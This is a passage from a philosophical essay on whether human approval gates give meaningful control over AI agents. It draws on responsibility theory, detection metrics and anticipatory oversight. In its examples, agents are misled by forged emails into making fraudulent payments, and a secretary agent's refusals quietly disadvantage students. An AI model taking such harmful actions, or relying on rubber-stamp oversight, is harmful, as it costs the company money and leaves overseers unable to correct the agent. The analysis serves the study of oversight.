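In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the kind of control that makes a person morally responsible for an action. It has two requirements. The "mechanism", meaning whatever process in the person produces the action, must be responsive to reasons. It must also be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing, for example. Someone who consciously settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the ownership requirement, since, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, they know that the process is random and can't blame the coin. They don't meet the first requirement, because the coin doesn't respond to reasons.

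Responsiveness also has two components. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to act on them. A reviewer who sees the forged email but doesn't realise that it matters has failed to recognise a reason. If she realises that the payment is fraudulent but approves it anyway to clear her queue, she has recognised the reason but failed to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the second failure with Matilda, who is told at a dance that her injured mother needs her. She keeps waltzing even though she agrees that she ought to stop.

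Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three degrees of responsiveness:

- A strongly responsive mechanism leads the person to recognise and act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise whenever there is one.
- A weakly responsive mechanism does so in at least one possible situation.
- A moderately responsive mechanism leads her to recognise such reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and to act on one in at least one possible situation.

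They hold that responsibility requires the moderate degree. Strong responsiveness is too strict a requirement, because anyone who knowingly did wrong would lack it and so escape responsibility. Weak responsiveness is not enough, because a person could have it while responding to reasons in a way that makes no sense. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain why a pattern is required, using the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for 50 dollars. Suppose he would recognise 5 million dollars as too much to pay, but not 6 million. Unless he has an explanation that makes sense of this, he doesn't understand what is wrong with the higher price, and we should not hold him responsible for the purchase.

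Requiring the refusal conditional to hold for every kind of danger comes close to requiring strong responsiveness. Fischer and Ravizza's objection to that standard does not apply here, because a company that installs a gate wants harmful requests refused, whether or not it could fairly blame the reviewer for approving them. A reviewer can be responsive enough to deserve blame for her approvals and still be a poor safeguard.

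### The process actually in use

Suppose Carla is a trained accountant who judges requests as well as the careful reviewer does, provided she reads them. This afternoon she is clicking yes without reading, and she approves a legitimate payment. Would she have refused if the account number had been a fraudster's?

Carla probably would have spotted the danger if she had read the request. But Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated, as Nozick holds fixed the method by which someone arrives at a belief. Carla clicked without reading, and that mechanism would have produced a yes whatever the request contained, so her approval was insensitive to the danger.

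The structural equations can express this rule. Let L be 1 if the reviewer looks at the request and 0 if she doesn't, and assume for simplicity that she always judges correctly when she looks. Then

Y = 1 − (S and L).

This equation reduces to the perfect judge's, Y = 1 − S, when L is 1, and to the constant approver's, Y = 1, when L is 0. For Carla this afternoon, L is 0, and do(S = 1) doesn't change that, so she still says yes. To get a refusal, we would also need do(L = 1), which changes how Carla works rather than what she is asked to approve.

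A weakness of the rule is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Fischer and Ravizza have no principle for deciding when two situations involve the same mechanism, and rely on examples and intuition. Suppose a scanner puts a red warning on requests with suspicious account numbers, and Carla reads any request with a warning. Her approval of a payment without a warning was insensitive if her mechanism is "clicking without reading", but sensitive to whatever the scanner can detect if it is "clicking unless there is a warning". The second description fits the equations better. The warning depends on S, and whether she looks depends on the warning, so do(S = 1) would have made her look. A good night's sleep might also have made her look, but it doesn't depend on the contents of the request, so it doesn't make her approval sensitive to them.

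Other philosophers equate control with the ability to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group it calls the new dispositionalists, including Fara, Smith and Vihvelin, who analyse this ability in terms of dispositions. They test for it by holding fixed whatever in the person underlies the disposition and asking what she would do in a range of situations where nothing interferes with it. Carla's training is intact, and she refuses forged payments in many situations where she uses it, so on this view she was able to refuse one this afternoon.

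That ability matters for blame. Wolf argues that people are blameworthy for acting badly only if they could have acted as reason required, though she sets no such condition on praise. If the prompt didn't show the forged email and the reviewer had no way of finding it, she has an excuse that Carla lacks. But the ability to refuse is a poor measure of how much protection the gate gives, because everyone at the gate can press n, and a constant approver may have the same training as Carla.

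### A reviewer who would save only the disk

A reviewer who would refuse only a command to erase the whole disk is weakly responsive, because she would refuse that one request for a good reason. This means she is not quite a constant approver. Whether she is moderately responsive depends on why she approves everything else.

The approver may recognise only one danger. If she objects to erasing the disk but sees nothing wrong with erasing every folder on it, she resembles the concert-goer who balks at paying 5 million dollars but not 6 million. Her pattern of recognising reasons is not understandable, so she does not meet the moderate standard.

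But she may recognise every danger and still let most of them pass because she thinks nothing less than losing the disk is worth an argument. She would then meet the moderate standard, which requires only that she recognise reasons in a regular pattern and act on at least one of them. Fischer and Ravizza defend this weak requirement by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Todd and Tognazzini report that many commentators have criticised the claim.

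Fischer and Ravizza discuss a similar case, an addict called Brown who resists his drug only when a strong reason gives him more energy or focus. They conclude that he is then acting from a different mechanism. By the same reasoning, the command to erase the disk would make the reviewer switch from her usual process to a different one, so her usual process would not be even weakly responsive to reasons. McKenna objects that the same mechanism might react to strong reasons but not to weaker ones. This seems a more natural description of the reviewer, because her refusal depends on what the command would do.

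Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, treat reactivity as a matter of degree. Their example is Marcia, who is depressed and breaks a promise to collect a friend from the airport. She would have left her flat to escape a fire or to collect a million dollars, so she meets Fischer and Ravizza's minimum. But Coates and Swenson consider her less responsible than Thomas, who broke the same promise to watch a film. They measure reactivity by how much the actual situation would have to change before the person acted on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. A careful reviewer might reject a payment because of a wrong account number, while the disk reviewer would reject a request only if it were an attempt to destroy the computer's contents instead of a routine payment.

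A generally responsive person can also have a blind spot. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. If his pattern of recognition is regular enough, he is responsible for slapping you under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, even though he could not see the reason against it. If it isn't regular enough, he is not responsible for slapping other people either, even though he sees why he shouldn't. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the theory must at least require that a person can recognise the reason actually present. A reviewer who is good at spotting dangerous shell commands may have a blind spot for forged invoices, so we have to assess her sensitivity to each kind of danger separately.

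Some reasons are visible only across several requests. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence every hour. Each action may have low stakes while the cumulative consequences are severe. A reviewer could meet both conditionals for every message and still approve a harmful series.

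### When she could not have refused

Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an action even if she could not have done otherwise. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) gives a typical version of his cases. Jones is deciding whether to cheat in an exam. Black, a neuroscientist, has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain and will use it to make him decide to cheat if he shows any inclination not to. Jones decides to cheat for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Many philosophers hold Jones responsible, even though he could not have done otherwise.

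Suppose Black's chip is in the brain of a reviewer who reads a legitimate payment request, finds nothing wrong and approves it. If the account number had been a fraudster's, Black would have made her approve the payment anyway. She therefore fails the refusal conditional as it stands, even though she judged the request as well as anyone could.

Fischer and Ravizza reply that responsiveness belongs to the process that actually produced the action. Black was idle, so the reviewer's own reading and judgment produced the approval. To test whether that process responds to reasons, we suppose that the account number is forged and leave Black out, and the reviewer then refuses. So the refusal conditional must specify that the reviewer answers by the same process and that nobody interferes with it.

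With that proviso, the conditional describes the reviewer's judgment but no longer the protection the gate provides. As long as the chip is in place, a forged payment will go through however well she judges, so the gate is useless even if the company gives her full credit for her approval.

### Reasons that were not there

Frankfurt's cases also raise a problem for reasons-responsiveness. If Black is irrelevant because he did nothing, it is unclear why a forged account number that was never there should be relevant. Sartorio illustrates this with two killers. Frank shoots his enemy out of revenge, but would have held back if he had learned that the man had five children to support. Insensitive Frank also shoots his enemy out of revenge, but would have done so even if he had learned the same about his victim. Their actions seem to have the same causes, as do the approvals of a careful reviewer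 and a constant approver who look at the same legitimate payment.

Sartorio (2018), in *Précis of Causation and free will*, a summary of her 2016 book, answers that the causes do differ. People who act freely do so partly because of the reasons they have and partly because of the absence of other reasons. She explained this to Marshall, in *An Actual Sequence View of Freedom*, with the example of eating an apple. Someone with an irresistible compulsion eats it because of a strong desire and would eat it almost no matter what. Someone who eats it freely does so partly because she has no reason to think it will give her a stomach ache or deprive anyone else, even if neither thought crosses her mind. Likewise, the careful reviewer approves the payment partly because nothing suggests that the account is a fraudster's, while the absence of such signs plays no part in the constant approver's decision.

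*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* objects that treating absences as causes lets in too many causes. If a lack of interesting films caused someone to stay at home, so did a lack of brutal intruders to drive him out. The article prefers the counterfactual account, arguing that a person's responsiveness helps explain her action by giving information about its causal history. Clarke's *Free will, causation, and absence* (2018) also challenges Sartorio's attempt to do without counterfactuals. Sartorio leaves open whether absences are literally causes and would accept some weaker explanatory relation instead.

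In the model of the gate, the absence of sufficient reason to refuse is S = 0, so we can apply the but-for test to it. Since do(S = 1) changes the perfect judge's answer but not the constant approver's, the absence was a cause of the perfect judge's approval only. If Black is standing by, do(S = 1) no longer changes the perfect judge's answer, because he would step in. But Halpern's repaired definition allows us to hold Black at his actual value, idle, and then S = 0 is again a cause of her approval, though still not of the constant approver's. At least in this model, Sartorio's view and the counterfactual account distinguish the same reviewers from each other, and both require us to work out what a reviewer would have done if there had been a danger.

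### Measuring the difference

To measure how far a reviewer's answers depend on whether requests are harmful, we can subtract one approval rate from another:

D = share of acceptable requests approved − share of harmful requests approved.

For the four reviewers and their 1,000 requests, the results are as follows.

| Reviewer | Acceptable requests approved | Harmful requests approved | D |
|---|---|---|---|
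| Constant approver | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Careful reviewer | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Surface reader | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A perfect judge would have a D of 1, and a reviewer who was always wrong would have a D of −1. Refusing at random raises the ResQu score, which was 0.62 for the coin-tosser and 0.09 for the careful reviewer, but it does not raise D. If one of the 20 harmful requests were a command to erase the whole disk, the disk reviewer would approve the other 19 and have a D of 0.05.

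D combines two things that signal detection theory separates. Psychologists use this theory to study how people pick out signals from noise. Applied to the gate, it assumes that each request arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that she refuses when her suspicion passes a threshold. Harmful requests arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her bias is her leaning towards one answer, which depends on where she sets the threshold. If suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, then

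d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of acceptable requests refused),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The careful reviewer refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests and about 1 per cent of acceptable ones, so her d′ is 0.84 − (−2.32), or about 3.2. A d′ of 0 would mean that she could not tell them apart at all.

The next table keeps her d′ the same and moves only the threshold.

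| Threshold | Harmful requests approved (of 20) | Acceptable requests refused (of 980) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias either way | 1.1 | 56 | 0.89 |
| The careful reviewer's own | 4 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Strong bias towards approving | 14 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Never refuses | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer can therefore score 0 because she can't tell harmful requests from acceptable ones, or because she can but never refuses. Carla hasn't read this afternoon's requests and can't tell them apart, so her d′ is 0 and she needs to start reading. The reviewer who recognises every fraud and approves it anyway has a high d′, and more information on her screen wouldn't change her decisions.

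A bias towards approving can also be reasonable. If the dairy operators are right nine times in ten about both full and empty containers, their d′ is about 2.6. But an operator who has weighed the consequences sets his threshold so high that he presses the button at every alert, so his D is 0.

### Why a log of approvals is not enough

A log shows how many requests a reviewer approved, but D requires two separate approval rates. If a is her approval rate for acceptable requests and h her rate for harmful ones, then with 2 per cent of requests harmful, her overall approval rate is

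0.98a + 0.02h.

The careful reviewer's overall approval rate is 0.974. A reviewer who approved every harmful request and about 97.3 per cent of the acceptable ones would have the same rate, and so would one who refused every harmful request and approved about 99.4 per cent of the acceptable ones. So the log is compatible with any D from about −0.03 to 0.99. If none of the requests was harmful, h is undefined, however long the log is.

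An auditor who later works out which requests were harmful can calculate D for that period, but she still doesn't know what the reviewer was responding to. If the harmful requests happened to have untidy justifications, the surface reader would score well, just as the classifier did while the wolves stood in snow. To find out whether a reviewer responds to the danger itself, a tester has to vary the requests, for example by taking an acceptable payment request and changing only the account number to a fraudster's. If the tester chooses at random which version the reviewer sees, D estimates how much the danger itself changes the reviewer's answers.

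Experimenters can test a reviewer by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones. They need to plant a fair number, because a reviewer who refuses 14 per cent of harmful requests still has about a 5 per cent chance of approving 20 in a row. They also need several kinds, in case the reviewer consistently misses one. The test must not change how the reviewer works. If she suspects a test and starts reading the requests, the results will show how well she judges when she reads, and her employer still won't know what she normally approves.

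## What does meaningful human control require of the gate and of the whole system?

Planted requests test one reviewer, but whether a forged payment goes out also depends on what the agent requests, what the software shows her and how many requests her manager sends her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, which they apply to the whole system of people and machines. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human moral reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand the system and their own responsibility for it.

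### Tracking facts and tracking reasons

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the final effect. The system must also track the morally relevant facts. A military system, for example, must correctly detect whether there are children at a target, and its response must depend on the moral reasons of the people who deploy it.

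A system can get one of these right and the other wrong. Suppose a company instructs its agent to pay only genuine suppliers. If the agent takes a fraudster's account number from a forged email, it has the facts wrong. If the directors decide to stop buying from a supplier that uses forced labour, but nobody changes the agent's instructions, the agent will identify the supplier correctly and keep paying it. It then has the facts right but no longer follows the company's reasons. The variable S in the model of the gate covers both problems, because it is 1 whenever there is sufficient reason to refuse. A tester who varied only the account numbers would miss the outdated instructions.

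Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose reading should change with temperature but not with humidity alone. A constant approver is like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, which is right only when the temperature happens to be 20. The surface reader, who judges requests by how tidy their justifications are, is like a thermometer that reacts to humidity.

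Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast causal control with rational control. People on a powerful drug or overcome by a phobia still cause their own behaviour, but it doesn't respond to reasons as it should. An agoraphobic may stay indoors even though he accepts that he ought to go out and help someone in the street. They consider a system that fails the tracking condition similar, even if it is efficient and pursues a worthy goal.

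They give several reasons why a causal contribution is not enough. A person may be able to influence one part of a process while other parts matter more morally. She may lack the information, options or psychological capacity to respond well, or she may misjudge what the machine can do. Similarly, some forms of legal liability for damages require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Criminal responsibility without these may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. The constant approver has causal control over the payments but lacks rational control.

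### Four combinations of agent and gate

Because the tracking condition applies to the whole system, the agent can do the tracking instead of the gate. Let S now apply to every action the agent considers, requested or not. A perfectly responsive agent requests an action only if there is no sufficient reason against it, so R = 1 − S. An unresponsive agent requests everything, so R = 1. As before, Y = 1 − S for a perfect judge and Y = 1 for a constant approver. Substituting these into A = R and Y gives A = 1 − S in three of the four combinations. Only the unresponsive agent with the constant approver gives A = 1, where every action goes ahead.

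Real agents and reviewers make mistakes. Suppose an agent considers 980 acceptable actions and 20 harmful ones. An unresponsive agent requests them all, while a responsive agent requests the acceptable ones but drops 18 of the harmful ones. The careful reviewer approves about 99 per cent of acceptable requests and 20 per cent of harmful ones, as before. D is now the share of acceptable actions that the whole system carries out minus the share of harmful actions that it carries out.

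| Agent | Reviewer | Acceptable actions carried out (of 980) | Harmful actions carried out (of 20) | D of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive | Constant approver | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| Unresponsive | Careful reviewer | 970 | 4 | 0.79 |
| Responsive | Constant approver | 980 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Responsive | Careful reviewer | 970 | 0.4 | 0.97 |

A system with an insensitive gate can therefore track human reasons quite well, and here the responsive agent with a constant approver tracks them better than the unresponsive agent with a careful reviewer. But the constant approver adds nothing to the tracking, since D would still be 0.90 if the company removed her gate.

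The last row assumes that the careful reviewer catches the agent's mistakes as often as she catches other harmful requests. This is optimistic, because an email good enough to mislead the agent may mislead her too. If she missed both of the remaining harmful requests, her only effect would be to hold up 10 acceptable actions, and D would be 0.89, slightly lower than with the constant approver.

Engineers can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't interact safely with cyclists and pedestrians. Similarly, if the agent's bank account allowed payments only to a fixed list of recipients, the forged payment would fail even if neither the agent nor the reviewer noticed anything wrong.

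Because tracking must be demonstrable and verifiable, an idle gate is a problem even if the agent works well. A company cannot prove human control by pointing to its reviewer's thousand approvals, because she would have approved the unresponsive agent's requests too. The evidence has to come from tests of whichever part does the tracking. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives credit for human oversight only if someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload, and it does not accept self-measurement when the stakes are high. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise recommends measuring what reviewers detect and how well they intervene, rather than checking that an approval prompt exists. It also points out that someone who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command.

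### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires only that the reasons be human. They may be those of the reviewer, designers, managers or legislators, so a system can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator's wishes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat which reasons are relevant as a moral question on which people can disagree.

Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) discusses a scale, later proposed by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, that orders these reasons from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons tend to be simple and close in time to the action, while distal reasons are more general and remote. When a self-driving car steers right, the proximal reason may be that the driver intends to steer right. More distal reasons may be that she plans to go home and wants to be well rested for work the next day. On this view, the car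 should respond to both kinds.

A system can respond perfectly to proximal reasons and still fail to respond to distal ones. In Baum and colleagues' example, a secretary agent declines meetings for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each refusal, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head considers mentoring an important part of her role and would object if she saw the pattern.

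Veluwenkamp argues that the theory also needs to distinguish motivating from normative reasons, and that the tracking condition should concern normative ones. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, often understood as a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Writers on meaningful human control have often described the reasons that a system should track as intentions or plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp objects that a drug addict also acts on a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, yet lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

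This distinction affects how we judge the constant approver. Suppose she wants to finish by five o'clock. Pressing y serves that aim, and she could press n if she ever wanted to stop an action, so the system follows her motivating reasons closely. It fails only on the normative reading, because the forged account number is a reason against the payment whether or not she cares about it.

The distinction also matters when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, although they are the wrong ones, and that it meets both of their conditions. For them, meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But if only normative reasons count, it is hard to see how the weapon meets the tracking condition, since those reasons on balance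 count against the attack.

Veluwenkamp then raises a problem with using tracking to decide who is responsible. According to classical utilitarianism and many related theories, moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The loss of 4,200 euros to a fraudster would then give the reviewer, her manager and the agent's developer the same reason to stop the payment. The reviewer would have no moral reasons that the others don't share, so the fact that the system tracks her reasons could not show that she is the one responsible.

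Veluwenkamp sees three ways to resolve the problem. Defenders of the theory can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but then they must reject some widely held moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, but then they lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. Or they can use tracking only to judge whether a system responds to the right reasons, and rely on the tracing condition to determine who is responsible. He finds the last option the most plausible.

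Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from people's roles. The head of the research group has a duty to supervise these students because she is their supervisor, and a duty of confidentiality because she belongs to her institution. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role. For an approval gate, it seems simpler to ask the two questions separately, as Veluwenkamp suggests. A tester can check whether the system stops forged payments without deciding whose reasons it tracks, and the company can then ask who should answer for a failure.

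### Can always approving be a considered policy?

A constant approver might say that she has good reason to approve everything, because the agent has an excellent record and reading each request takes time. The dairy operators had a similar defence, since pressing the button at every alert was their best policy. To assess the approver's defence, we should ask whether she would still approve everything if the agent's record got worse.

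Suppose reading a request costs 1.50 euros of the reviewer's time, a harmful payment loses 4,200 euros and she would catch 80 per cent of the harmful ones. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, reading is worth the time when

p × 0.8 × 4,200 > 1.50.

If we ignore the harm from mistaken refusals, she should therefore read the requests when more than about 1 in 2,200 is harmful. If the agent's rate is 1 in 10,000, she can reasonably approve everything. In the earlier example, 20 in 1,000 requests are harmful, which is about 45 times the threshold.

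A reviewer who approves without reading, but would start reading above the threshold, responds to reasons when she chooses that policy, though not when she clicks to approve. If she would approve everything whatever the agent's record, the calculation doesn't affect what she does, and she can't use it to justify her approvals.

To change her policy in time, she would also have to learn that the agent was doing worse. She can't learn this from her own log, which contains only approvals however the agent behaves, so she needs other information, such as complaints from suppliers or an audit of past payments. She should also reconsider her policy whenever the developers replace the agent's model or give it a new tool, since its record may then be a poor guide to what it will do.

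Even if the reviewer's policy is well founded, her individual approvals don't depend on the details of each request. The policy reflects how often requests are harmful but not the account number on this one, so the forged payment still goes through. If nobody needs to judge these requests, the company could issue a standing permission and save the reviewer the clicks. Keeping the gate may mislead colleagues who assume that she is checking. She is also accountable for the policy, just as someone who decides by coin toss is accountable for deciding that way.

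### Tracing an approval back

People can be responsible for an outcome even if they could not respond to reasons when they brought it about. A drunk driver may have been unable to drive safely when he caused an accident, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to everyone who designs, deploys or uses a system. At least one of these people must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that same person responsible for those effects.

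A reviewer who has stopped reading requests is in some ways like the driver. Suppose she read every request in her first week, was skimming by her second month, and now presses y before taking in the text. She may be unable to judge the forged payment when it appears. But if she knew what the agent could do and noticed that she had stopped reading, she could have asked for a break or a smaller queue, and her responsibility traces back to the times when she could have asked. The comparison is imperfect because the driver made a choice that everyone knows is dangerous, while her habit grew through hundreds of clicks that each seemed unimportant. If nobody warned her and she didn't notice the change, there may have been no earlier moment when she knew enough to be responsible.

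Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that people who use a system should check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot could have made this check but didn't, he may be responsible for a collision that his plane's automated systems later prevent him from avoiding. But the pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them was at fault, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unreasonably hard. A new reviewer could likewise ask how many requests she will get, whether the prompt shows where an account number came from and whether pressing n stops the payment.

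The answers may show that her manager has given her an impossible job. Suppose he assigns her 600 requests in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each. If a request takes two minutes to read, she can read only 240, and she approves the other 360 unread to keep the work moving. If 12 of the 600 are harmful and are spread evenly through the queue, she reads about 5 of them. If she catches 80 per cent of the harmful requests she reads, she stops about 4, and her overall detection rate is 32 per cent.

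Responsibility for the rest seems to trace back to the manager. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Kamm on a case in which a captain makes Jim choose one prisoner to be shot and threatens to have them all shot if he refuses. Kamm holds that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the dilemma. The manager similarly left the reviewer to choose between approving requests unread and holding up the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, if the queue exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing less important ones or adding reviewers. It also recommends tracking how many requests each reviewer approves per hour and how long she spends on them. The manager would have seen the problem from those figures.

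Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority to control a system, and that her authority should not exceed her ability. They describe a manager who has the final say on hiring but only signs off on an AI system's recommendations. Because he takes no real part in the assessment, he may lack the ability to use his authority. They also warn against making people scapegoats for a system's failures. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

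Sometimes nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know the limits of an autonomous weapon but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At an approval gate, the developers may know that forged emails can mislead the agent but rely on the reviewer to catch any bad payments that result. The reviewer may know that she will have to answer for a payment but think the agent has checked the account.

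### Which conditions for effective oversight does the constant approver meet?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
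- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the courses of action open to her and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

In their view, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They also hold that oversight can be more or less effective, and that how effective it must be depends on the context.

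A reviewer who approves every request still has causal power if the gate works, because pressing n would stop the action. If pressing n did not stop it, she would have only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Whether she meets the other conditions depends on why she approves everything.

| Why she approves everything | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
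|---|---|---|---|---|
| She clicks out of habit | Yes | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| She has no time to read | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| She sees the dangers but wants to clear her queue | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The two entries are doubtful because Sterz and colleagues leave open whether a person who becomes careless because a machine has been reliable has lost self-control or no longer has the intentions her job requires. They consider a lack of self-control likely if the work is so dull that a normal person can't help letting her mind wander.

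None of these reviewers is effective, but they differ in responsibility. The one who sees the dangers is morally responsible for her approvals. The two who don't know what they are approving are not responsible when they click, although we may be able to trace responsibility to an earlier decision by them or someone else. A reviewer with a considered policy is harder to classify, because she knows a lot about the agent's record but nothing about the payment in front of her.

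### Setting the rules before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues doubt that people can oversee agents only by reacting to what they do. If a person reviews every action, there is little point in having an autonomous agent, but if she looks only for patterns afterwards, she may discover the harm too late. They propose adding "anticipatory oversight", in which the person in charge sets the terms on which the agent will act before it starts. She writes these down in a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content, which might look like this for an agent that pays suppliers:

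- Purposes: pay genuine invoices on time.
- Limits on what the agent may do: make no payment above 10,000 euros.
- Considerations for cases the rules don't settle: late payment hurts small suppliers most.
- Triggers for handing over to a person: a supplier's account number has changed.

The agent then works within this agenda, and the person in charge reads the records of its actions and revises the agenda. For example, the head of the research group might discover from a week of declined meetings that she never told the secretary agent to give students priority.

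The gate remains only for requests that meet a trigger. If 15 of the 600 requests in a shift involve a changed account number, the reviewer can read them all in half an hour. The other 585 depend on how well the agent follows the agenda. Developers can train the agent to follow it, build limits into its software and restrict it from outside, for example with monitors that halt it. Baum and colleagues apply the tracking test here too, which means the agent's behaviour should change when someone changes the agenda.

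Baum and colleagues make three further demands. The agenda must be able to express reasons and exceptions, because a flat list of rules will not fit every case. People must be able to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, which they cannot do if the records are a million justifications, too many for anyone to read. And revisions to the agenda must reach the agent reliably and soon enough to matter. They conclude that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until developers can meet these demands.

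### Answering for harm without being at fault

Baum and colleagues hold that if an agent does a kind of harm that the person in charge had a duty to guard against, she owes an answer even if she did nothing wrong. They call this "strict moral answerability". Being answerable means that others can legitimately demand her reasons, which is different from being blameworthy. She might justify the outcome by showing that the agenda was adequate and the agent acted properly. Or she might admit that the agenda was flawed but offer an excuse, such as that she could not reasonably have known about the flaw. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

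The people whose interests the agenda should have protected have a right to ask for the answer. In the secretary example, they include a student who missed out on supervision and a colleague whose unpublished work the agent passed on. They keep that right even if the head of the group can't reconstruct how the agent reached its decision.

Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for what they did only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which they lack if the harm was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, adopt his reply to this objection. He distinguishes the opportunity to notice a reason when acting from the earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. Someone who writes and revises an agenda has the earlier opportunity, even if she could not have foreseen the particular case.

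If she writes a careless agenda or neglects to read the records, she can be blamed in the ordinary way. If she does her part but the agent's software fails to follow the agenda, the provider is answerable. Several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them. By this reasoning, the manager who assigned 600 requests is answerable even if he thought the queue was manageable, because he could have tested it. The reviewer may be answerable too, if she had the chance to report that she couldn't keep up.

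### Objections to anticipatory oversight

Agendas and inspection records may create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues accept that people could produce these documents just to satisfy a regulator, and claim only that their demands make this easier to recognise. The danger is serious because a constant approver could also sign an agenda at the earlier stage without thinking about it, and tick off the records without reading them. Her signature would then be as insensitive to what she approves as her clicks were, and it would cover thousands of actions instead of one. An auditor could test for this by planting a harmful pattern in the records, as testers plant harmful requests at a gate.

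Luck also partly determines whether an agenda covers the cases that arise. Baum and colleagues reply that the person in charge owes an answer either way. Luck may affect whether she can justify what happened, excuse it or do neither, but a failure she could not reasonably have anticipated doesn't count as her fault.

Their proposal takes a lot of time and attention, and they expect it to fail if the person in charge has no support. Her employer's policies may restrict what she can put in the agenda. The people the agent affects also need recognised standing and resources to challenge what it does.

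Finally, Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility covers only deployments in which one person is in charge, not those in which several people share oversight, agents negotiate with one another or an institution is in charge. At a company's payment gate, the company is usually in charge and the reviewer shares oversight with her manager, so the account would need further work before anyone could use it to decide who is responsible for a forged payment.

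## What does a gate achieve if its reviewer never refuses?

A reviewer who never refuses stops none of the agent's actions, including forged payments. Her answers leave the company with the same gains and losses as if the agent had acted without asking. The gate may still delay actions, record them or discourage bad requests, but these benefits don't come from her answers.

### Putting values on the thousand requests

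Suppose each acceptable action is worth +1 to the company, each harmful action −100 and each refused action 0. The agent makes the same 1,000 requests as before, 980 acceptable and 20 harmful. Without a gate, the company gains 980 and loses 2,000, a total of −1,020. The table gives the totals for the four reviewers, both for this case and for a milder one in which each harmful action is worth −10.

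| Policy | Acceptable actions | Harmful actions | Total if harm costs 100 | Total if harm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 980 | 20 | −1,020 | +780 |
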